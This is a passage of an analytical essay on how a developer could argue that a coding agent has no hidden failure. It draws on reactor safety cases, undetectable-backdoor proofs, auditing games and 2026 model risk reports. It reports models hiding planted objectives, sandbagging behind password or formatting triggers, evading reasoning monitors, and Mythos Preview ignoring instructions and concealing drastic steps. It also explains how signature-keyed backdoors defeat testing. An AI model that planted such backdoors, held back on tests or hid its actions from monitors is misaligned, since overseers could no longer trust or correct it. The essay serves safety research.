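If an argument needs only one of two independent parts to hold ("or"), a tenfold reduction in the doubt about either part cuts the total doubt tenfold. If it needs both ("and"), the total doubt is at least as large as the doubt about the weaker part, as the Fréchet bounds showed. Even without independence, the doubt about "first or second" is at most the smaller of the two doubts, so adding a doubtful alternative may not help but cannot weaken the argument. A 1 per cent doubt about the secondary channel helped bring the reactor's figure down to one in 100,000, but the same doubt about N leaves at least a 1 per cent doubt about the joint claim.

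The reactor's safety case also contains an "and", because it requires that there be no common fault *and* that at least one channel do its job. This is why C adds to the total instead of reducing it by multiplication. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the danger with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on its way from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The plane had plenty of fuel, but the computer that moved it between tanks could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms, but they made the independent monitor's warning depend on the wrong test of whether the fuel computers were healthy.

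The alternative must also be available when it is needed. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1989), a minister said Sizewell B's primary channel was designed to protect against all faults, but the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults", so the reactor had only the primary channel for the rarest faults. If 1 per cent of demands fell outside the secondary channel's scope, and the primary failed on one in 1,000 of those, they alone would add 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, to the probability of failure. The safety case would then have to rely on those faults being rare.

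### A simple channel for M

The company could try to give M's safety case the same structure. Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems in which a complex channel performs the task and a simple monitor checks it. Engineers can prove that such a monitor meets its specification, or generate it automatically from the specification. For M, the monitor might be a small program that blocks every command outside a short approved list. The claim would then be "M has no hidden failure, or the monitor is perfect". If the company has a 10 per cent doubt about N and an independent 1 per cent doubt about the monitor, its doubt about this claim is one in 1,000.

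This works only for harms that a simple monitor can recognise. It could stop M from sending a customer's files to an outside address, provided that no approved command can get round the block. A back door is harder to stop, because M would write it into the code the customer asked for, using only approved commands. The company can specify precisely which commands M may run, but nobody has a comparably simple rule for telling back doors from legitimate code. Proving that the monitor meets its specification would not help if the specification left out back doors.

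A second AI model could check M's code for back doors, but a large neural network is not a simple channel. Engineers did not think 100,000 lines of conventional code could plausibly be called perfect, and a network's learned weights are far harder to analyse. If the reviewing model is almost certainly imperfect, q is close to 1 and the bound p × q is barely lower than p. The company could instead multiply p by the measured rate at which the reviewer misses back doors, but it would then need to know how often M's failures coincide with the reviewer's.

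These failures might coincide often, since two models with similar training may overlook the same flaw. M may also be capable enough to write a back door that the reviewer is unlikely to notice, whereas reactor faults are not designed to evade the protection system. Littlewood and Rushby were deliberately pessimistic about reactors when they assumed that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first does. That assumption may be close to the truth for a capable model that is trying to get past its safeguards. The layered protections around OpenAI's newest models raise the same problem.

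Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is cautious even about two conventional computer systems. It generally accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system, and considers it an "open question" how to show that two complex systems are independent enough to multiply their figures. Where a large release of radioactive material is possible and a safety case needs a stronger claim, ONR expects a simple hardware-based second system, though it may accept two different computer systems after a special review. EDF and AREVA responded to the regulator's concerns about the UK EPR, a later reactor design, by offering a backup without computers and lowering their reliability claims for the computer-based systems, according to ONR's assessment.

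The company could follow that example by limiting what M can do and lowering its claims accordingly. If a simple monitor reliably keeps M off the network, the argument that M won't steal data through the network no longer has to rest on N, but the argument that M's code has no back doors still does.

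## Models with planted failures

A company can test how well it finds hidden failures by having one team build failures into models and a second team look for them. The share of these planted failures that the second team finds is an estimate of its detection rate. Cryptographers have shown that some failures can't be found by any search of this kind, however skilled the team.

### Backdoors that no test finds

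In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could give the model a *backdoor*, a secret mechanism that lets anyone with the right key get an application approved by altering it very slightly. (A backdoor in this sense is part of the model itself, unlike the back door that M might write into a customer's code.) They prove that the firm can do this to any such model and that the bank could not detect it by testing.

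The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm attaches a signature checker to the finished model. The checker treats every loan application as a message followed by a possible signature, and overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. The bank could test millions of applications without seeing any difference, because finding even one that triggers the checker would amount to forging a signature.

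The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof also covers only tests that the bank can run in a realistic amount of time, since with unlimited time the bank could try every possible signature.

The same construction should work on a coding agent. Someone who can edit M's weights could make M write insecure code only in projects that contain a comment with a valid signature. Behavioural tests would then have a detection rate of practically zero for this failure.

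This result concerns examiners who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone reading the weights, who might notice it. Like the company with the scrambled monitor record, that reader would then know that M has a failure but still could not find an input that triggers it.

For examiners who see the weights, the 2022 paper has a stronger but much narrower result. The result covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest firm can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient examiner can tell the tampered network from an honest one. But M has many layers, and training adjusts all of them,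 so the proof does not apply to it. This backdoor is also easy to copy, because the firm activates it by adding the key to the input, and anyone who sees an application before and after the change can work out the key.

Later proofs cover more networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) allows any training method, provided that the trainer then obfuscates the network, rewriting it so that nobody can see how it works. M's developer could decline to obfuscate M. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Even unlimited computing power would hardly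 help an examiner tell a backdoored network of this kind from an honestly trained one.

The key in their construction lets its holder change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The claim that no such pair exists is therefore false for every network in the class, and the backdoored ones differ only in that somebody holds a key. If M were a network of this type, its developer should try to show that nobody has a key instead of trying to show that no such pairs exist.

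### What follows for M

Fitch's proof left open the possibility that no feasible examination could settle N, which would make N unknowable. These cryptographic results come close to showing this, but only for certain models that somebody built to defeat the examination. Even if some models have backdoors that no efficient test can find, it does not follow that nobody can know that M has no backdoor.

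The company trained M, so unlike the bank, it can also check who had access to the weights, whether the training code ran as written and where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar checks for the bank, such as making the firm prove that it ran the agreed method with properly generated random numbers. These checks take substantial resources, and they help less when the customer also relies on the firm's expertise. If the company suspects its own staff, it is partly in the bank's position. But if it can rule out tampering, the cryptographic results give it little reason to doubt N.

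Outsiders might still add examples to M's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through labels that mark whether each example contains the trigger. If M can learn the trigger rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can run the same training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

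Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, while a company trying to establish N has none. The proof is about working out what the trigger is, and does not show that anyone could discover that one exists. It suggests that a cryptographic backdoor requires more than poisoned labels, for example direct access to the weights or the random numbers, which the company can guard.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. One of its examples is a program that adds numbers (modulo some fixed n) but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y without knowing which inputs fail, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has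 it add the two results, so that the u's cancel. Each of the three steps goes wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so the answer is right at least 55 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions with a new u will almost always be right.

Their proofs apply when the correct answers nearly follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function. It is hard to see how anyone would break "write a payment module" into random pieces that combine in this way. If a comparable method for M did exist, though, the company would need to know N about the cleaned version instead of M as it came out of training, and the evidence would come from the cleaning method instead of a search.

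### Auditing games

In an early game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective based on reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams found the objective. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how much teams differ on one failure but gives little idea of how many different failures a team would find. The game had no clean models, so nobody could raise a false alarm.

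Anthropic later automated part of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game on sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. If M did badly on purpose in a test of hacking skills, the company might release it with too few safeguards, even though sandbagging might not be harmful in itself. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models for a blue team to audit. Two were sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tasks unless its input began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces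 instead of two. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

At first, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They correctly flagged Oak, but they also flagged all three benign models and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the auditors did not trust them enough.

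The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to sixteen correct answers per test. Cedar's scores jumped after a single example, and the auditors caught it, but they stopped suspecting Oak. In each phase they found one of the two sandbaggers. They wrongly suspected all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. Taylor and colleagues warn that there were too few models to estimate rates. They also think the auditors would probably have caught Oak given time to train it on the hacking puzzles.

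Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the benign models as well, so improvement after training is not reliable evidence of sandbagging. Developers can still use the training as a precaution without first detecting sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that they do so for now. The training must include the right kind of task, however, because training on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not help. For M's back door, the company would need to include projects that use the payment library, and it has no special reason to think of them.

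Auditors do much better when a model is not trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. The researchers conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic, which is a narrower claim than N.

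### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench is the largest set of planted failures so far. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the same language model, making 56 models. Many of the behaviours are mild, such as flattering the user. One is similar to M's back door. When the model writes a reward function, which scores another AI system during training, it leaves a weakness that the other system could exploit.

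The researchers planted the behaviours by training models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using either a basic method or a stronger one that also penalised admissions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

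With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. In these continuations, the audited model sometimes revealed what it had been trained to hide. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some models and hurt on others. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

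Some of the behaviours had a trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by conversing with the model. When it used a tool that had the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, it discovered the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent investigated that detail. A similar tool might lead M to invent a customer with a payment library.

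These success rates are not detection rates in the sense N requires, because every model in the set had a planted behaviour and the agent knew there was one to find. If the company ran the same agent on a clean version of M, it would still get ten guesses, and it would have to test each one on M and discard those that proved wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues think checking a guess is easy compared with coming up with the right one, so this may be manageable. But if the checkers missed the trigger for a real failure, a correct guess would look wrong.

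### From detection rate to N

After its ordinary tests, the company still gave M a 5.2 per cent chance of having a hidden failure. Write h for that chance and d for the detection rate of an audit. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden failure after a clean audit is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)].

As in the earlier example, this gives 2.7 per cent for a detection rate of 50 per cent and 0.55 per cent for a rate of 90 per cent.

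But the company has to estimate d from only ten planted failures. Suppose its auditors find nine. If their true detection rate were below 61 per cent, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding that many. The company can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence only that d is at least 61 per cent. At that rate, a clean audit leaves a 2.1 per cent chance of a hidden failure, almost four times the chance if d were 90 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other results, treating each planted failure as an independent trial and ignoring false alarms.

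| Planted failures found | Chance of hidden failure in M at the observed rate | Lowest rate supported at 95% confidence | Chance of hidden failure in M at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0% | 37% | 3.3% |
| 7 of 10 | 1.6% | 39% | 3.2% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.55% | 61% | 2.1% |
| 29 of 29 | 0% | 90% | 0.5% |

Finding three planted failures out of three is weaker evidence of a high detection rate than finding nine out of ten. To bring the chance of a hidden failure below one in 1,000, the company would need a detection rate of about 98.2 per cent. To show that rate with 95 per cent confidence, its auditors would have to find 163 planted failures without missing one. This is far fewer than the 4,600 simulated demands that engineers need for a modest claim about a reactor, but building a model with a convincing hidden failure takes much more work than simulating a demand.

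The lower limit is deliberately cautious. Someone who began with no opinion about d and then saw the auditors find nine of ten planted failures would put the probability of their finding the next one at 10/12. With that estimate, a clean audit leaves about 0.9 per cent. A safety case should specify its method, since the figures differ by more than a factor of two.

False alarms matter too. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors flagged every clean model but only half of the sandbaggers, so a "clean" verdict was, if anything, evidence of sandbagging. Suppose that an audit of M detects 90 per cent of hidden failures but also flags 30 per cent of clean models. A clean result would still be useful, leaving about a 0.8 per cent chance of a hidden failure. But if the audit flagged M, the chance of a real failure would be only about 14 per cent. Executives who knew that figure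 might be tempted to release M anyway, so the company needs to decide before the audit how it will follow up an alarm.

### Whether planted failures resemble real ones

These figures apply to M only if the auditors would be about as likely to find a failure that arose on its own as a planted one.

Planted failures are probably easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Developers usually plant them through brief extra training on one narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training leaves readable traces inside the model. A failure that developed gradually throughout M's training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their password-locked models were easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperformed to serve its own goals would be. Auditors in a game also know that someone has probably planted a failure,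 and roughly what kind.

In other respects, planted failures may be harder to catch than unplanned ones. The red team in the sandbagging game chose its models and tests to beat the auditors, while nobody designs an accidental failure. It also trained the underperformance in directly, so the models did not have to reason about it in writing, which removed one of the best ways of catching them. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning, although it might also adapt to the audit. The auditors were also not allowed to know how the models had been trained, whereas the company knows a great deal about how it trained M.

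In AuditBench, the agent's success rate depended on how the same 14 behaviours were planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents with the basic method of concealment, and in 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger method. Since the method of planting can more than halve the success rate, the rate for a failure that nobody planted could easily fall outside this range. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

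In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) come closer to failures that arise by themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a *fishing* trip, 8.7 per cent of the answers were harmful, in ways unrelated to recipes. In another experiment, they trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 per cent insecure code, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under standard questioning, but 22.3 per cent of the time when instructed to format its answer like code.

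The researchers chose the bad data deliberately, so these failures are not entirely natural. But nobody designed the triggers or trained the models to conceal anything, and the models still passed the standard tests. Training a model on good behaviour without first finding the fault can also hide the failure instead of removing it. When the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave on prompts that resembled code.

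If the company does not know which kind of failure M might have, it can average its detection rate over the kinds. Suppose it thinks a hidden failure in M is equally likely to be an easy one, which its audit finds 90 per cent of the time, or a hard one, which it finds 20 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is then 55 per cent, and after a clean audit there is a 2.4 per cent chance that M has a hidden failure. Eight-ninths of that chance comes from hard failures, so a second audit of the same kind would achieve less than the first. It would lower the figure to about 1.8 per cent, whereas an independent search with the same average rate would lower it to 1.1 per cent. The reactor engineers had the same problem with demands that were hard for both channels.

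The company would therefore do better to add a different kind of search. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found all resembled the bad training data or its accompanying instructions, so the company could look for insecure code in M's training data, note what sort of project it came from, and test M on similar projects. If some of that code used the payment library, this search would have a good chance of finding the back door. To measure this search's detection rate, the company could train copies of M on data with a few bad examples mixed in, and ask people who do not know what the bad examples were to find the resulting failures.

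## Arguing that a model is unable to hide a failure

The company could argue that M lacks the abilities it would need to hide a failure, instead of searching for hidden failures. This looks easier than establishing N, because testers can give M a task and see whether it succeeds. Researchers developed safety cases of this kind in 2024 and 2025, when the best models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

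### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. In a *control* argument, it is safe because he is in jail, and in a *trustworthiness* argument, because he does not steal. A *deference* argument relies on the security firm's head, who says that the diamond is safe. For AI, this would be a credible AI adviser vouching for another system. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four arguments in this order as models became more powerful.

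To make an inability argument, a red team first lists the ways a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it. It then designs safer *proxy tasks* that any model able to carry out those dangerous plans could also complete. For example, a model that cannot open an account on a website for paid online work probably cannot support itself on the internet. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of the tasks and checks that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability after release, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the model and its users.

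A claim that M is unable to do a task has the same logical form as N, since it means that no way of prompting, equipping or training M would let it succeed. But abilities come in degrees, so testers can try easier versions of the task. A model that cannot find a flaw in ten lines of code probably could not break into a bank's computers, even with a better prompt. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between the task a model fails and the dangerous one a margin of safety. N has no obvious equivalent of this margin, since a model that writes sound code in almost every project may still leave a back door in one.

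They therefore thought inability arguments could provide strong evidence and that developers could already make them. But they rated the arguments "weak" on scalability, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

### A safety case for scheming

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, apply these ideas to scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They break the risk into three factors:

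P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme).

If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. Each of their arguments tries to make one of the factors small.

*Scheming inability* concerns the first factor. To scheme, a model must realise that somebody with opposing goals oversees it, think of a response, such as playing along for now, and carry it out. Some models can do this only in reasoning that a monitor would easily recognise, so a developer can still monitor them. Others can disguise the reasoning in their output, or do it without writing anything down.

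*Harm inability* and *harm control* both concern the third factor. The first is the argument that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even if nobody tried to stop it, while the second takes the safeguards into account. Arguments about alignment address the second factor. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that alignment arguments could only play a supporting role in a safety case, because researchers did not agree on how to make them.

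Both inability arguments make four assumptions about testing. The list of relevant abilities must be complete, the tests must cover all of them, the results must predict what the model does in real use, and the testers must bring out nearly everything the model can do. There was no agreed procedure for ensuring that the list was complete.

In a worked example, an invented company wants to use an agent to prepare training data for other models. The agent can do tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours, and Balesni and colleagues expected developers to have such agents by early 2026. The agent could secretly corrupt the data. The company trains the agent's model on a random half of the ability tests and scores it on the other half. The model does well on most tests of visible scheming and shows some ability to disguise its reasoning, so the first inability argument fails.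 The second also fails, because the agent succeeds in about half of its attempts when testers tell it to corrupt data in a simulation.

The company falls back on control. After several rounds of improvement, its safeguards miss about 1.5 per cent of attacks. Half of the missed attacks still fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves a risk of about 0.75 per cent per attack. The figures are invented, but the example shows that a control argument can contain an inability claim. If the agent made mistakes only in the simulation, the risk would be 1.5 per cent.

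### From inability to N

Suppose the company does establish that M cannot hide a failure. N still does not follow. M's back door could go unnoticed without any effort by M, simply because no tester used the payment library. To reach N, the company needs a further premise:

(1) M cannot hide a harmful disposition.

(2) If M had a harmful disposition and could not hide it, the tests would have revealed it.

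(3) The tests revealed none.

(4) So M has no harmful disposition, and N is true.

Premise 2, the added premise, requires the tests to include the triggers of whatever failures M might have, which brings back the problem of the incomplete list. Without it, the inability claim supports only the weaker conclusion that a failure would have appeared *if* the tests had included its trigger.

That conclusion still helps the company. If M cannot tell tests from real use, or cannot act on the difference, then tests drawn from ordinary use are a fair sample again, and the reactor engineers' arithmetic applies to B. The tests could still miss rare failures. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave at only one opportunity in 10,000. Even if it could not recognise a test, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 of them.

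After M's ordinary tests, the company gave it a 5.2 per cent chance of having a hidden failure. Suppose 2.2 percentage points came from failures that M would actively conceal, and 3 from failures whose triggers the tests had missed. A perfect inability argument would rule out active concealment and leave a chance of about 3.1 per cent.

Balesni and colleagues recognise this gap. Their first argument assumes that a model incapable of scheming will not cause the kinds of harm they fear from scheming. Yet other researchers had trained a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, and a model can learn to do this without being able to devise the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues do not count this as scheming, but they think a full safety case should cover it, for example by showing that nobody tampered with the training data.

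Clymer and colleagues make a similar replacement in their trustworthiness arguments. A developer asks whether a model is only pretending to be safe, instead of whether any input would make it misbehave. But the developer must first show that other causes of serious failure are unlikely, including triggers that somebody planted in training.

### Google DeepMind's tests

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case with test results in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the case and describe its argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

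According to the argument, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people are using it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, lacked at least one of these. With H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for stealth and A for awareness:

H → (S ∧ A)

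¬S ∨ ¬A

so ¬H.

The second premise is an "or", so one reliable negative result would be enough.

The researchers used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests included covering up an earlier action, breaking rules during a long strategic task and steering a person's decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the two that the reviewers considered most informative. But in the decision test, models swayed people undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

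Models did not reliably pass the awareness tests either. But nine of the eleven tests required the model to notice the same thing, that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. They considered the results moderate evidence for narrow claims about these tasks, but weak evidence about real use. Phuong and colleagues had themselves warned that their human comparisons were few and noisy, and they expected the case to cover only immediate successors within four months.

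The reviewers also challenged the first premise, because severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though nobody was hiding anything. M could cause a similar loss with one bad change to a customer's trading system. A model's surroundings can also supply what it lacks. For example, if M's instructions describe the network it runs on, M does not have to work that out.

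Finally, the demand for stealth at the level of top humans assumes that staff watch the model at least as closely as they watch each other. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore suggests that this argument was really a control case.

### Was the model trying?

A model may fail a test of situational awareness because it lacks awareness, or because it has awareness and does not act on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that the scores cannot distinguish the two. A low score shows inability only if the testers used good methods and the model was not holding back. To avoid having to prove that M has no hidden failure, the company must therefore prove that M is not hiding an ability.

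Suppose the company starts with a probability of 0.80 that M lacks some ability, 0.15 that it has the ability and would show it, and 0.05 that it has the ability and would hold back. M gets a low score. This rules out the middle possibility, and the chance that M is holding back rises to

0.05 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 0.059.

More tests of the same kind will not lower this figure, just as more ordinary tests could not push N above its limit.

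The possibility that a model held back on tests also weakens an "or" argument like Google DeepMind's, that the model lacks either stealth or awareness. If the chance that the model had each ability were 10 per cent, and the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be 1 per cent. A 5 per cent chance that it has both and held back on every test would raise the total to nearly 6 per cent.

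Developers know about the problem. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) claims that its model had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but warns that the company lacked "high confidence" in its methods for bringing out those abilities. The report separately considers whether deception could have distorted its assessment.

The company might try to show that M is *unable* to hold back. But a low score on a test of that ability would again count only if M had not held back on that test. Balesni and colleagues therefore do not let a developer use this argument when the test measures the abilities needed to hold back. If the company could answer each doubt only with another test score, it would face a vicious regress, because it could never trust one score without needing the next.

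Testers can train M on correct answers to very similar tasks, which should improve its performance whether or not it was trying before. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, this kind of training restored the full performance of models that had been holding back. The company then has to assume that M cannot resist the training, instead of assuming that it was trying. This is still a claim about inability, but resisting training is a far more demanding ability, and in 2024 it seemed well beyond existing models.

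The examples must also be good enough. If they come from a weaker source, or from a model that was itself holding back, M may learn to perform below its best. They must also suit M: if a model solves physics problems best by running simulations, training it on algebraic solutions could hide what it can do. In tasks with many steps, M may notice that its situation no longer resembles the training examples. Balesni and colleagues left open whether an advanced model could use this to hold back again.

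Another way to stop the regress is to start with a model too weak to underperform deliberately, then test successive models that are each slightly stronger than the last. If scores normally rise with general ability, an unexpected dip or plateau would be suspicious. This argument fails if the ability to underperform deliberately emerges all at once between two tests. Developers can also read a model's reasoning or examine its internal activity, though reading the reasoning is unreliable if the model can disguise it.

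None of these methods is certain, but each adds evidence beyond the original score, so the regress need not be vicious. Suppose training would reveal the ability in nine out of ten models that were holding back. If M still fails after training, the chance that it is holding back drops from 5.9 to about 0.6 per cent. The company would have to measure the nine-in-ten rate on models known to be holding back, as with planted failures.

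### Inability arguments in 2026

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. It cites the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the attack on Hugging Face. This evidence is stronger than low scores because one clear success refutes a claim of inability.

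Google's models have also changed since the 2025 case. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Although that study looked at what models tend to do, a model that reasons this way is evidently capable of such reasoning. Google DeepMind called its capability levels for misalignment exploratory in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, and set no explicit limits on acceptable risk for them. Version 3.1, which the company's *Frontier safety* page dates to April 2026, has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

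According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on its tests for AI research and misalignment but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant level. Inconsistency gives only limited reassurance when many people use a model, because a model that succeeds at a harmful task one time in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

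Google relies at least partly on control for its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google monitors the model's reasoning and actions so it can step in and stop the model if needed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on AI control and deliberate underperformance. From that report, the commentator Zvi concludes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

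An inability case would probably fail for M too. To work overnight on unfamiliar code, M has to plan, remember what it has done and understand the system it is working in. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers deliberately improve these abilities because they make products more useful, so even a sound inability case would soon be out of date.

The company could still make an inability case for a weaker model that checks M's work. In the worked example by Balesni and colleagues, the invented company tries this first, because the weaker model fails the tests of scheming ability and so seems safe to trust. But the weaker model misses too much of what the stronger agent does, so the company has to replace it with a checker for which it can't make an inability case.

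## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model capable of serious damage. Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. Both companies published assessments that offered evidence for B and for N and a way of combining it, though neither framed its assessment as a case for "B and N".

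### What Anthropic concluded about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines whether Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research. It focuses on use inside Anthropic, where staff let the model write code and work on long tasks with little supervision. It does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

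The evidence for B was good but mixed. On nearly every measure Anthropic had, Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released. But the model sometimes ignored its instructions and took drastic steps to get around technical obstacles. In rare cases, earlier versions then seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty or concealment of this kind in fewer than two completions in a million. The company admits that when it first let staff use the model, it did not know how much risk the model posed.

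Anthropic compares Claude Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the better guide for harder climbs. Similarly, a model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still do more harm if people give it more important work.

On N, Anthropic concluded "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. It argued by elimination. The assessment had found no sign of such a propensity beyond the behaviour already described, so one of three things must be true:

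(1) The model has no such propensity.

(2a) It has one and concealed it during the assessment.

(2b) It has one, but the assessment did not bring it out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

Anthropic accepts 1 but argues that 2a and 2b are both unlikely. For M, 2a is a failure that M would actively conceal, and 2b is the back door that was never triggered because nobody tried the payment library.

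### Could the model have concealed something?

Anthropic's case against 2a is an inability argument. To pursue hidden aims in most situations, a model would have to think about them without writing the thoughts down and avoid giving itself away. Anthropic tested these abilities in several ways. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete both an ordinary task and a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 per cent of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, whereas earlier models almost never did. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation, and no recent model could reliably keep it secret.

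A model might also escape an audit by misbehaving very rarely. To test this, researchers asked models to perform a harmless action at a chosen low rate. The models could do this under some conditions, such as when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, but not under realistic ones. Mythos Preview was worse at this task than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

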